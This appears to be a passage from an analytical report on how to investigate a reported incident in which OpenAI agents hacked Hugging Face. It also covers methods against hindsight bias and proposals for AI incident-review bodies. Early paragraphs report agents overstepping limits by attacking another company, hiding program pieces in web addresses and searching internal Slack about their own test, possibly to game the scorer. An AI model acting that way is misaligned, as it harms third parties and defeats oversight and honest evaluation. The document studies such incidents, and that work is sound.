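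At first, the agents could only load web addresses, not send data, so they hid pieces of their programs in the addresses. The Parse team and several outside researchers scanned millions of links and reassembled more than 80,000 programs and other messages. They published their findings on 25 September in Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence. It had known that the agents used link shorteners, but it hadn't known about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months.

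The group found that agents had searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for information about their own test. Agents trying to learn how the scorer worked would be expected to do this, but agents looking for answers might have done it too. The links show what the agents tried to run but not why, so the links alone cannot settle the disagreement about motive.

The public traces are most valuable because OpenAI had no control over them. Swarm traces includes a dataset that anyone can examine, although the group removed passwords, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems, some at that company's request. METR and Redwood's evidence shows the agents' reasoning but is mostly private. An explanation that fits both sets of evidence is safer than one that depends on either alone. This method will not work for every incident, since an AI system that fails inside a hospital or a bank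 may leave no public traces.

### Procedures that could limit the two biases

Several procedures may protect investigators from continued influence and hindsight bias, but the evidence behind them varies a great deal.

The first is to list rival explanations and what would rule out each one. The hospital's engineers might write this on Monday, then update it on Tuesday after finding that the cancellations began an hour before the vendor's update arrived:

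| Possible cause | Confidence on Monday | What would rule it out | Confidence on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's update | 60% | Cancellations that began before it arrived | 0% |
| A wrong setting | 25% | The same cancellations in a test copy with the setting corrected | 62.5% |
| Something not yet considered | 15% | Nothing directly | 37.5% |

The Tuesday figures are based on the assumption that an early start was equally likely under the two remaining explanations. Their probabilities therefore stay in the same ratio, and the wrong setting rises to 25 / (25 + 15) = 62.5%. It is now the most likely explanation, even though the engineers have found nothing that points to it. Without the last row, it would have reached 100%, and they might have closed the case.

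The experimental evidence favours listing reasons against an explanation over listing more explanations. In a second experiment with her mock police file, O'Brien found that people became less biased when they had to say why their chosen suspect might be innocent, but not when they were asked to name more suspects. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested a formal version of the procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses, on 50 intelligence analysts. They found mixed evidence that it reduced bias and signs that it could make judgments less consistent. A short list with clear tests is therefore easier to defend than an elaborate scoring system.

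If the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers, they should not have had them already. Using the procedure in July would have prompted investigators to check when the agents first produced working flags, and the result would have cast doubt on that explanation. This is easier to see in hindsight, and the facts were scattered across a vast number of logs.

Investigators can also record their confidence before seeing new evidence. Research on hindsight bias gives this practice good indirect support. Some forensic laboratories follow a similar rule, in which examiners record an opinion of the crime-scene evidence before seeing a suspect's sample. But O'Brien's first experiment gives a reason not to name a suspect early. Recording a probability for each explanation, with the best argument against it, is probably safer than writing down a favourite.

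Investigators can also reconstruct what people knew at the time, as accident investigators have long done by asking why an action made sense to the person who took it. Experiments on hindsight offer only modest support for this practice. It requires records with reliable times, which OpenAI's transcripts lacked for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI recovered the exact times. A reconstruction of staff decisions should include the false alarms and routine messages that people were handling that day, because important warnings look impossible to miss in a file that contains nothing else.

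Reviewers who have not seen the first account can also help protect an investigation from a premature explanation. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had judged a match years earlier, but said that the pair came from a famous mistaken identification. Four of the five no longer called it a match. This is evidence that misleading context can change an expert's judgment, though the study was very small and comparing fingerprints is different from investigating AI incidents. After a famous AI incident, it may be impossible to find a specialist who has not heard the official explanation. Investigators could still give outsiders transcripts without names or dates and ask what goals the agents seemed to be pursuing.

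AI models may make this easier. An investigator can give a fresh copy of a model the evidence without the official account, and repeat this many times. The model would need to have finished training before the incident and have no web access. Nobody seems to have tested whether this method produces better explanations of AI incidents.

The last procedure is to log every changed conclusion, with its date and the evidence that changed it. The evidence for this procedure comes from long practice, including the duty to reopen air accident investigations, rather than from experiments. Wijk and colleagues included an appendix on how their understanding had changed over the three visits. They also noted that some results came from earlier, smaller sets of transcripts and that they could not repeat those experiments on the full set. These details let readers judge which findings are most likely to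 change again.

### Who should investigate

MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that, after the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition asked the administration to open an independent investigation with the help of outside auditors. A standing body could have staff and access agreements ready before an incident, whereas a one-off inquiry has to arrange both while evidence is disappearing.

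One such body, a US government panel called the Cyber Safety Review Board, recently got Microsoft to correct an official explanation. In September 2023 Microsoft published what it believed was the likely way Chinese hackers had obtained a key that let them read US officials' email. It admitted to the board in November that this explanation was inaccurate. By the board's account, Microsoft corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. The board had no subpoena power, so it could not compel anyone to hand over evidence or testify. It also depended on the government of the day to keep it running, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

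Several people have since proposed investigative bodies for AI. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to find the root causes of significant incidents. In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, Common Dreams reported. In November, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal in Congress to bring back something like the old board with a wider remit.

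Other proposals deal with parts of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes an investigation procedure that the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, has written for Utah's AI policy office. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

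| Proposal | What it would add | Powers it would need |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Independent agency that finds causes and recommends repairs | Subpoenas for records and staff, copies of the model |
| Arnold and Llerena | Federal agency that investigates AI companies | The same, plus the right to publish without a company's consent |
| Bill described by DiMolfetta | Review board for cyber and AI incidents | Subpoenas, and protection against sudden dismissal |
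| AI Kill Switch Act | Incident reports and preserved evidence | Authority and staff to examine what companies preserve |
| Aspen's framework for Utah | Standard procedure for a state office | Access to records that developers hold in other states |
| METR | Company logs and independent study of the worst incidents | A legal right of access, because a company could otherwise refuse |

Any of these bodies would also need a clear rule for when it can act. California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in identical words, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The highest threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The Institute for Law & AI therefore considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face attack was reportable. An investigator limited to such incidents might have been unable to investigate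 that attack, the largest case of the year.

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers define what counts as an incident before one happens, as part of a system modelled on those in aviation, nuclear power and hazardous biology. This would leave a company less room to choose a convenient definition afterwards. Investigators should also be able to examine near misses, as the NTSB can in aviation.

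Congress may investigate AI incidents itself before it creates a body to do so. On 2 December, House Democrats signalled plans to examine AI companies over the recent hacks, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Unlike METR, a congressional committee can compel testimony. But its members campaign for re-election and gain more from finding a culprit than from leaving a question open.

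A permanent investigator would need a large technical budget as well as legal powers. OpenAI raised METR and Redwood's rate limit on its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute at their request. A public agency that had to ask the company under investigation for computing power, and for a model to analyze the company's logs, would have much the same conflicts of interest that METR and Redwood had to disclose.
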